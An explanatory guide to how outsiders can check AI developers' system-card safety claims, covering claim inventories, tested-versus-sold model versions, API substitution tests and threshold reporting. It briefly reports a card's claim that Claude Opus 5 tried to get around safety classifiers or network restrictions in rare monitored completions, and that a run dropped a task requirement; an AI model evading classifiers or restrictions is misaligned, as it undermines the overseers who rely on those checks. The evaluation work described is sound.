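# Checking AI developers' safety claims without access to model weights

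## What system cards claim and what outsiders can see

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it added. Some companies call it a model card or a model report. The developer's own staff write it, and some cards also include short accounts of tests by outside organisations. The cards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, matter most for safety.

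System cards contain safety claims as well as scores and descriptions. A safety claim is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability, is adequately safeguarded, behaves as intended or is fit for release. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety claims from descriptions by how the information is used. A benchmark score on its own is a description, but the card's writers make a safety claim when they use the score to argue for release or to argue that the safeguards suffice.

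The developer cites these claims to justify releasing the model, and a bank or hospital that buys it may have no other evidence to rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that investors, insurers and policymakers also need to know whether the promised safeguards exist.

A few governments run institutes whose staff can examine frontier models. Vishwarupe and colleagues name those of the UK, the US and Japan, with similar bodies emerging from the EU's AI Office and India's AI Mission. A ministry elsewhere that has to decide whether its tax office may use a model has the system card, whatever other countries' institutes have published and sometimes the product itself. The product may not be available, though. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos, its most powerful model, to foreigners on national security grounds, and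 lifted the ban about two weeks later, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story from July.

### From safety policy to release decision

A safety claim depends on a series of choices, and published system cards seldom show all of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues made up an example that does, for a fictional model called Frontier-7B.

The chain starts with the developer's safety policy, which sets a threshold for a kind of harm, here help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or halt. Frontier-7B's threshold, labeled CCL-3, is medium "uplift", where uplift is the extra help a person gets from the model over what they could manage without it.

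Next, the company's red team (people who deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail) tests the model with 2,400 prompts, and a panel of judges scores the answers. The test uses launch candidate v3.2.1, which is a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. The testers have switched off the safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitors and access rules meant to stop harmful use) because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

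Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. In the example, they do almost none. They ask each question without worked examples or a harness. A harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control software that testers can place around a model so that it can search, plan and try again.

The score stays under CCL-3, the company claims that Frontier-7B is below the threshold, and the release can go ahead without the extra safeguards.

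A reader of the card would normally see little beyond the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that companies almost never publish the protocol behind red-team summaries of this kind or the reasoning behind the threshold. Yet the claim depends on every choice above. A low score on questions asked once, without tools, is weak evidence about what the same model could do with a search tool and a hundred attempts. If the company trained the model further after v3.2.1, the score describes a model that no customer uses. The fictional company also admits that it did not estimate how often the judges err, measure how closely the offline test resembles real use, or control for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

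The same example includes a more modest claim, that Frontier-7B refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a public set after extra training, up from 71%. Anyone with the prompts and access to the product can check the 94%. The 71% presumably comes from a checkpoint without the extra training, which the company has no reason to sell, so outsiders can't check the improvement, which is the main point of the claim.

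### Levels of access

Checking any part of such a chain requires access to the model and information about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) combines the two into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses a four-step scale of how much of a model's internals an evaluator can access. For a reader of a system card, it is easier to classify access by what a person can obtain.

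**Public documents.** Anyone can read the card, the developer's safety policy, evaluators' reports, leaderboards and press coverage of incidents. From these, a reader can check whether a claim is tied to a threshold, whether its numbers agree with numbers from elsewhere, and whether the company left out anything its own policy would lead one to expect. A reader can't establish from them that a number is right. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

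Anyone with a subscription to the public product, or an account with its API (the interface through which other software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs), has black-box access. They can query the model but cannot see its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This is enough to rerun a public benchmark, test the model on unfamiliar kinds of data, or red-team it, for example by attacking its safeguards and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. Dangerous capabilities are much harder to test this way. If the product refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, that is evidence that a safeguard works but almost no evidence about what the model knows.

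Because the developer runs the API, it can also see the test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, connect this risk with the decision to test OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private questions of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and not on the fully held-out set.

A few organisations get special access to a model, often before release and under contract. The most useful kind is access to a version without safeguards, which lets evaluators look for the upper limit of the model's abilities. They can also run the same test on both versions to measure directly how much the safeguards contribute. Access to reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes on the way to an answer, can reveal abilities and risks that do not appear in the answer.

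The developer sets the terms, though. *Expanding External Access* describes evaluators who still get inconsistent access, information they often cannot verify, and days for testing when they would want weeks. Most people learn about this level of access only second-hand, from a paragraph in a system card or an evaluator's own report.

An evaluator with full access to a model's weights can trace which internal features drive an answer, search for hidden backdoors and train the model further to find out what else it could do. A developer can let outsiders do this work without giving them a copy of the weights, which Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access. Outside assessments of closed models seldom include this kind of work. Some companies let anyone download the weights, but the download does not include the training data, so researchers still cannot be sure whether the model was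 trained on the test questions.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to whistleblower protection. A company earned a point for each indicator its disclosures satisfied. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or clarify, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

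The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon scored in the middle.

Plenty of the index concerns energy use, data labour and other things with little bearing on a safety claim. The indicators on tests, risks and safeguards look like this:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
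| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to rerun the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |
| The list of risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to rerun the risk tests | 1 |
| The outside parties it contracted to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
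| Code and prompts to rerun the safeguard tests | 0 |

The zero for train-test overlap matters because a model that saw a benchmark's questions during training may score well from memory, and the reader cannot tell how much of the score that explains. Safety scores can be inflated in the same way, since a model trained on a public set of harmful prompts may refuse those prompts and still answer new ones. Even IBM, which scored a point on almost everything else, did not report the overlap adequately.

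The average score was 58 in 2024, but the drop since then overstates any decline in disclosure. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only 9 carried over unchanged, and the team deliberately made several indicators stricter. The mix of companies also changed. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but neither in 2025, and only 7 companies agreed to submit a report, down from 14 the year before.

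The scores also describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4. The 2025 edition is the third, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented it as the current one in October 2026. In July 2026, a panel from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, graded nine companies on a broader set of safety practices that included information sharing. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got an A in any category.

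### The most consequential claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the pattern they see in these gaps an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, the more a result matters, the more researchers must publish so that others can rerun it. They find the reverse in frontier safety. A result on a standard image-recognition test comes with code, weights and a fixed test set, and the prompts for a general knowledge benchmark are often public. Safety benchmark results tend to appear as a summary percentage, and a red team's finding on weapons as a few sentences of prose. For a company's most consequential conclusion, that a model poses low risk to society, they find no method that a reader could trace.

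The ranking is a judgement made in a position paper, and the index only partly supports it. Of the 12 companies that published capability results, 2 made them reproducible; of the 4 that published risk results, 1 did. These numbers are too small to show that reproducibility declines from capabilities to risks. Publication does drop steeply, from 12 companies for capabilities to 4 for risks and 3 for the effect of safeguards. The firmer conclusion is that companies rarely make any of their tests reproducible and report much less about risks than about capabilities. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report less about risks because capability scores sell products, while risk results may invite lawsuits.

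Vishwarupe and colleagues' best single case is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which they count as the most cooperative disclosure anyone can currently observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute each published an evaluation. Even so, Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

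Some of this secrecy is justified, and Bucknall and colleagues give reasons for both developers and evaluators. Weights cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could misuse them. Training data may contain personal information. A detailed account of the safeguards would help people get around them. Evaluators also keep some material secret, because a published test set soon leaks into training data, and a good test of weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous material. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the relevant detail should stay confidential, and conclude that independent auditors should see it on the public's behalf.

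Other omissions are harder to justify. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a developer could give each model version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing to competitors and let readers check that the tested model is the one on sale. They add that a company might be vague about versions so that it can show evaluators one and sell another. Developers could also report train-test overlap as a percentage without exposing the test questions.

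Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to adopt a rule for evidence that must stay secret. Authors would have to show the evidence to qualified reviewers in confidence or, if that is impossible, narrow the claim to what the accessible evidence supports. Companies have no such obligation when they write system cards, but readers can apply the rule without the companies' help.

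An outsider checking a system card first lists its claims, identifies which model the company tested, and looks for missing thresholds and for limits of the tests that the company did not mention. The next step is to consult outside sources, including evaluators' statements, public leaderboards, independent red-teaming, and reports of misuse and incidents. It makes sense to rate each claim as supported, partly supported, untested or contradicted only after both steps.

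## Listing the claims and identifying the model tested

Developers edit system cards after publishing them, so an outsider should start by saving a dated copy. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a web page on 9 July and added a passage about automated red-teaming on 3 August. OpenAI also issued a PDF dated 9 July, which makes a better record. The July card listed six main points, one more than the preview version OpenAI had published on 26 June.

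Most corrections are trivial, but some aren't. Anthropic changed its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 on 6, 10 and 17 February 2026, the month of the model's release. According to the card's changelog, one benchmark score dropped from 70.7% to 70.6% on 10 February. Anthropic also reworded a commitment that day, changing "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", which it said was the wording of its original promise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" six days after release, which describes a different test. OpenAI (2026) corrected health scores in its GPT-6 Astra card after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

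### Extracting and sorting the claims

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Its safety claims mostly appear in the executive summary, in the conclusions at the end of each chapter, and wherever the company explains its release decision. The reader copies each claim word for word, with its page number, and traces it to the test it is based on.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to submit such a list, which they call a claim inventory, with every paper that makes safety claims. For each claim, the researchers would state its scope, the material a reader needs to evaluate it, and any uncertainty caused by changed checkpoints, weak elicitation or differences between the test and real use. Companies don't have to supply a claim inventory with a system card, so readers have to make their own.

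It helps to sort the claims into five types, because each type calls for different outside evidence.

| Type | Example from a 2026 card | Where to look for outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Opus 5 is "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting software vulnerabilities (Anthropic) | Evaluators' tests, leaderboards |
| Threshold | Opus 5 does not cross CB-2, the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic) | The company's own policy, evaluators with special access |
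| Safeguard | The cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" (OpenAI) | Independent red-teaming |
| Behaviour | Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (Anthropic) | Evaluators' behaviour tests, incident reports |
| Process | OpenAI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 more intensively than those of any earlier release (OpenAI) | Statements by the outside testers |

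A single sentence often contains two claims. OpenAI writes that the GPT-5.6 models are a step up in cybersecurity but do not reach Critical, the highest level in its risk framework. The first half is a capability claim and the second is a threshold claim. They need separate rows because the first could be true and the second false.

Each row also needs a label showing whether its claim is descriptive, such as a score, or normative, such as the judgement that a model is safe enough to release. The claim that Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions, on which human experts averaged 0.221, is descriptive, and another laboratory with the same questions could confirm or refute it. The claim that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2 is normative because it combines many scores with a judgement about which of them matter, so a reader can accept every score and still reject the conclusion.

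### Rewriting a claim so that it can be checked

A claim is ready to check when it includes the model version, the configuration, the test, the result and the decision the company based on that result. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and arrived at similar requirements. They ask that every score come with its benchmark, metric and prompting method, and that every outside assessment identify the version tested. When they filled in a form based on these requirements for the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base, they had no metric to enter for 6 of its 11 capability scores and nothing to enter under safety tests.

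Sometimes the card contains everything needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, opens with the announcement that OpenAI is treating the new release as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. With details from the later pages, this becomes:

At maximum reasoning effort, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four laboratory troubleshooting tests. OpenAI therefore applies the safeguards it requires for High capability.

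A reader can now look up the fourth test (44.14%, against a threshold of 54%) and ask whether outsiders have run any of the others.

The claim about blocking ten times more potentially harmful activity is harder. A checkable version would be:

> GPT-5.6 Sol, as released in July 2026 with all its cyber safeguards on, blocked *a* of *n* requests that *some judge* had labelled potentially harmful. *A named earlier model* blocked a tenth as many of the same requests. OpenAI considers this enough for a broad release.

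The summary sentence gives only the model and the ratio. The ratio could describe a rise from 0.1% to 1% or from 9% to 90%. It also doesn't show how much of the "potentially harmful" activity came from people defending their own systems, and OpenAI acknowledges that the measures hinder benign users. The reader looks for the missing entries in the safeguards chapter and leaves any that aren't there blank in the inventory.

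Some sentences cannot be fully rewritten as testable claims. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". "Very low" has no unit and no test that could show it to be wrong. The comparison with earlier Sonnet models is more useful, because a reader can ask which measurements got worse and by how much. The sentence therefore becomes two rows, one for the judgement that risk is very low, which outsiders can only find more or less plausible, and one for the differences from earlier models, which they can look up.

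The claim that Opus 5 misbehaved in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions also needs rewriting, because the rate includes only detected attempts in Anthropic's own use of the model. The rewritten claim would have to include how many completions Anthropic monitored and how many attempts its monitor misses.

### Choosing which claims to check first

Nobody can check every claim in a card, so reviewers first check the claims the release depends on, beginning with those that have the least evidence.

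In the Opus 5 card, that puts the CB-2 claim at the top. Anthropic ran two automated tests for this threshold, one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting which modified virus shells will assemble. Opus 5 cleared Anthropic's bar for notable capability on both and scored about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field, citing weaknesses it saw in Opus 5's longer work, and gives one experiment as an example. The model had to run a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to one target protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had two tries, delivering 17 unranked designs in one after dropping the requirement that they not bind to the second protein, and nothing in the other. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated such experiments at scale, and three runs are a small base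 for ranking two models with such similar test scores.

A suspicious gap in the tests matters less if filling it could not change the decision. In August, OpenAI skipped one of its three tests for Critical capability in biology, virus-shell prediction. The July version of Sol had come closest to the threshold on that test, scoring 0.529 against 0.600. On the other two tests, the August version scored 5.27% against a threshold of 30% and 12.55% against 90%. OpenAI's rule requires a majority of the tests to exceed their thresholds, so even a high score on the third would not have changed the classification. Anyone worried about this would do better to question the majority rule than to try to reproduce the missing test.

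After these, the order depends on the reader. A school would move up OpenAI's results for users under 18, and a company that lets the model run commands on its servers would move up the claims about agents exceeding their instructions. Process claims can usually wait, because outsiders can rarely check them against anything except a statement from a tester named in the card.

### Finding out whether the tested model is the one on sale

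The second step is to record exactly which model produced the result behind each claim. Results in Anthropic's Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot (Anthropic's word for a checkpoint) with safeguards on, "unless specified otherwise", but the exceptions include some of the most important tests.

For the chemical and biological tests, Anthropic ran several snapshots and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reported the highest score any of them got on each test. This is a cautious way to estimate an upper limit on capability, but the scores may not all come from one model, let alone the one customers use. The protein experiment used an early snapshot of Opus 5, so a reader can't tell whether the model on sale still gets stuck in the same way. Testing a different model is less cautious here, because Anthropic cites the early snapshot's failures as evidence that the finished model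 is less dangerous.

The August update of GPT-5.6 has several kinds of mismatch between the model tested and the model released. Its cyber results come from what OpenAI calls "near-final, representative checkpoints". OpenAI says it introduced no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and the launch. Other training might have had that effect, though a large change seems unlikely over such a short final stretch. OpenAI did not run its tests for AI self-improvement on the August version, because the model performed much like the July one on several general measures.

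The model's name doesn't identify the version either. From 6 August, people who used GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT got the August version, while people who used it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or in ChatGPT Work still got the July version. A researcher who attacks GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex and compares the results with the August document is testing a different model from the one the document describes.

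Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, can also differ between the test and the product. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest setting available to users, because most use happens there, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but Plus and Pro subscribers can raise the effort to the highest setting, where OpenAI measured capabilities but not refusal rates. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation running in parallel. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it judged that the difference could matter.

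A product can pass a question to another model. Vals AI (2026), a company that runs benchmark leaderboards, tested Opus 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback for requests that Opus 5 refused. The pair scored 84.64% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. When Vals AI counted every answer that used the fallback as a failure, the score was 81.27%. The difference was below half a point on most of the other tests for which Vals AI gave both figures.

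An outsider's results may differ from the developer's because of safeguards. OpenAI tests refusals on the model without the filters it adds to the product, so an outsider who finds fewer harmful answers in ChatGPT has not contradicted the system card. Nor does a lower score on a dangerous task with the public product contradict a score the company got with the safeguards off. A higher score with the public product would be a serious finding, because it would suggest that the company's tests had not drawn out the model's full abilities.

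Updates after release can also change a model's scores. The August document includes scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model in ChatGPT: the original, a May update and a June update. On the test for gore, the original avoided disallowed output in 60.4% of cases and the June version in 82.7%. On a test with long simulated conversations about self-harm, the original scored 83.9% and the June version 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on the self-harm test, higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant but lower than the June version it replaced. OpenAI reported the decline, but a reader with only the original version's score would have concluded that the new model was an improvement. OpenAI publishes addenda for some updates on its *Deployment safety* page, including an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so the page is worth checking before each comparison.

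### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

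The success rate doubled, but each checkpoint had only 10 attempts. A Fisher exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. There are 167,960 ways to distribute their 9 total successes over the 20 attempts, and in 31,060 of them the first checkpoint gets three or fewer, a probability of 0.185. Counting equally lopsided splits in favour of the first checkpoint doubles this to a two-sided *p* of about 0.37, well above the 0.05 that researchers usually want *p* to fall below before they rule out chance.

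The test does not show that the checkpoints are equally good, either. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one, so the newer checkpoint could be much better or no better. With 30 attempts per checkpoint and the same observed success rates, *p* would have been about 0.04.

AISI's second piece of evidence is that the newer checkpoint finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint never finished it. AISI's first post doesn't give the number of attempts for that task. If it was also 10, the difference has a *p* of 0.21. Two results that point the same way make a real improvement more likely but don't establish one. AISI sensibly warns that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates,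 but these numbers are weak evidence for that.

The inventory needs to list the checkpoint tested for both company and evaluator results. If a company's card gives 3 of 10 and an evaluator later gets 6 of 10 from a newer version, the results don't conflict.

### Testing which model an API serves

So far the matching has relied on what developers and evaluators write, but many buyers get their models through resellers, who can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits such indirect services, which it calls shadow APIs. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of 17 third-party services in which 45.8% of the endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) failed an identity check. In one kind of case, the seller advertised GPT-5 but served GLM-4-9B, a small open model that GPT-5's system card doesn't cover.

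Statistical tests can detect this from outputs alone. Gao and colleagues' *Model Equality Testing* (2024) set the pattern. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects many answers from each, and compares the two collections. The comparison needs a function *k* that measures how similar two texts are, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character. Where *x* and *x′* are answers from the trusted copy and *y* and *y′* are answers from the API, the tester then computes

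MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero if both sources serve the same model, because answers from different sources then resemble each other as much as answers from the same source. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels "trusted" and "API" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large. Gao and colleagues tried candidate tests on a million answers from five models, including versions whose weights had been compressed to save computation.

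*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports two weaknesses in the test. A dishonest provider can substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. When a provider did this for a fifth of requests, the test caught it about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. The test can also flag honest hosts, because they run the same model on different software and their answers can differ enough to look like a substitution.

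Zhu and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to detect partial substitution. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer. The copy also gives the probability of each piece of text, so the tester can rank the API's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly over many prompts. If the ranks cluster at one end, the API is serving something else.

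That method requires the weights. Anyone can download an open model and produce a trusted sample of its answers, but authentic answers from GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 come only from the developer or a cloud company that sells the model with its permission. An outsider can therefore make two comparisons. One is between a reseller and the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a test that requires only the ability to query both. *KBF* (2026) takes a similar approach, using harmless factual questions to identify a model by the limits of its knowledge. According to the paper, a failed test shows only inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the conditions tested. The *AgentProv* test compares which tools a model calls in fixed situations, on the argument that ordinary text is becoming a less reliable way to identify models that act as agents. It distinguished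 all 630 pairs of checkpoints in its authors' tests.

The other comparison is between the developer's API today and the same API at an earlier date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single piece of text from 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to it. It detected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. For APIs that don't return probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares plain outputs from an initial stage with outputs from a later one. Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause. The developer may have trained the model further, compressed it, or merely changed the standing instructions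 it receives before each conversation.

Such a comparison requires earlier outputs, so on the day they save the card, a reader with API access should also send a fixed set of prompts, several times each and at fixed settings, and store the answers. If a later test detects a change, the card's results may no longer describe the product, and the reader has to look for an addendum or treat the affected claims as untested for the new version. The public never had access to the checkpoints the company tested before release, so outsiders have no outputs from them to compare and depend on the company's description of its own tests to match those checkpoints to the released model.

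## Finding missing thresholds

The next rows to check are the threshold claims, such as Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2. An outsider can verify such a claim only if the developer has published how it defines the threshold and how it decided whether the model crossed it.

A complete threshold claim has six parts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes sample passages for an imaginary model report that together contain all six. The threat is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most dangerous listed pathogens. The level of concern is PhD-level advice on specialised laboratory techniques, in a form such a group could follow. The deciding result, which the imaginary company registered with an outside body before testing, is a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory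 troubleshooting. The baseline is also 60%, the score of science undergraduates. The model's score, given in another sample passage, is 47.3% on average over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The reasoning is that choosing an answer from a list is easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that can't beat undergraduates at the easier task lacks the worrying capability.

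A score below the 60% line is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a score above it is only minor evidence that the model has it, and further testing is needed. If the model had scored 75%, the company could not have used this argument for safety and would have needed another one.

The test set-up also affects the score. Another sample table gives the 47.3% for standard conditions and 63.7% for the same model with additional software around it, higher resource limits and the best of five attempts. With a 60% threshold, the first score would rule out the capability but the second would not.

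Each part has a question that shows whether it is missing:

| Part of the claim | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what harm, and with what skills and money? |
| Level of concern | How much help from the model would be too much? |
| Deciding result | Which score would have changed the conclusion, and did the company choose it before testing? |
| Baseline | How well do people with known qualifications do on the same version of the test? |
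| Score | What did the model score, over how many runs and with what margin of error? |
| Reasoning | Why does this score justify this decision, and which tests mattered most? |

### The STREAM standard

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a much more detailed version of this list for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat (3 criteria), its construction and grading (9), elicitation (3), the model's performance (3), baselines (5) and the interpretation of results (5).

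For each criterion, a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing. It earns half a point for the criterion on deciding results if the company states whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For the full point, the company must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly and disclose whether it set them before or after the test. A report also earns full credit, without any ranges, if the company states that the test matters little to its safety assessment.

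Only information in the report itself counts. A company that uses a public benchmark but omits the human scores gets no credit for them, even if they are published in the benchmark's original paper. However, a company may withhold dangerous details without penalty if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them publicly.

McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. A company could score full marks by running a useless test and describing it perfectly. An expert could at least see from the description that the test was useless.

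### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the results describe the industry's better reports. All three had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed.

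Two authors independently compared each test with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and asked the companies' safety teams to flag errors before finalising the scores. Only one author did the first round for Gemini, because time was short.

The comparison uses 23 criteria instead of 28 because some are alternatives. For example, a company that used human graders doesn't have to describe an automated grader. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were fully met. Each report on its own met far fewer. The best-documented tests in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, those in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and those in the Gemini report 5 of 19. The companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying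 one another.

No report met the remaining seven criteria on any test. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: sample questions, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would falsify the company's conclusion.

For Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers of the report can't tell whether the questions ask for facts or plans. Publishing one of them with the dangerous words blacked out would have helped.

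Falsification conditions are harder to supply. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither had explained what combination of results would have led it to a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish an indicative, non-binding set of such results in advance.

Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. Their paper is more useful for knowing which gaps to look for than for judging any company's current reports.

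### What a human baseline changes

In Google DeepMind's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on each of six chemical and biological tests, which looks like ordinary progress.

Reed and colleagues then added human experts' scores from published studies as a baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests Google DeepMind reported and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

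One of the six comparisons is unfair to the human experts, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge. The experts took a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. If a question had five options, a random guess would succeed one time in five on the easier version and one time in 31 on the harder one. On the other five tests, Gemini beats the experts on at least two and roughly matches them on the rest.

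Expert-level scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, since these tests measure only part of what an attacker would need. But scores below expert level could have ruled out the danger, and without them Google DeepMind needed another reason to conclude that the model was safe.

### Conclusions without reasons

Google DeepMind's stated reason was that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published only the six multiple-choice results. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that rates AI companies on safety, uses this as an example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025). He mainly argues that companies report results that often look strong, then call the model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

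OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The o3 report included four biology tests. OpenAI described one as close to saturated, meaning nearly too easy to show further progress, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI did not explain what separated a model on the cusp from one past it, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

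Anthropic published thresholds for many tests, but he objects that it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. It also repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which it treated as possibly dangerous. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because both models could be above the threshold for danger.

Google DeepMind didn't publish its thresholds for cyberattacks either, but Stein-Perlman is less critical here because he accepts that the scores were low enough to suggest the model wasn't dangerous. A missing threshold matters most when the score is high or close to that of experts.

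The companies have a reasonable defence for not setting fixed thresholds. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, because nobody yet knows how much each test should count. A rigid rule could also give the wrong answer if one test turns out to be flawed. But a company can use judgement and still explain it. OpenAI came closer to this in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, which gave a threshold beside each biology score and a rule for combining them. Outsiders can now argue about whether those thresholds are right, which they couldn't do with the phrase "on the cusp".

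### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

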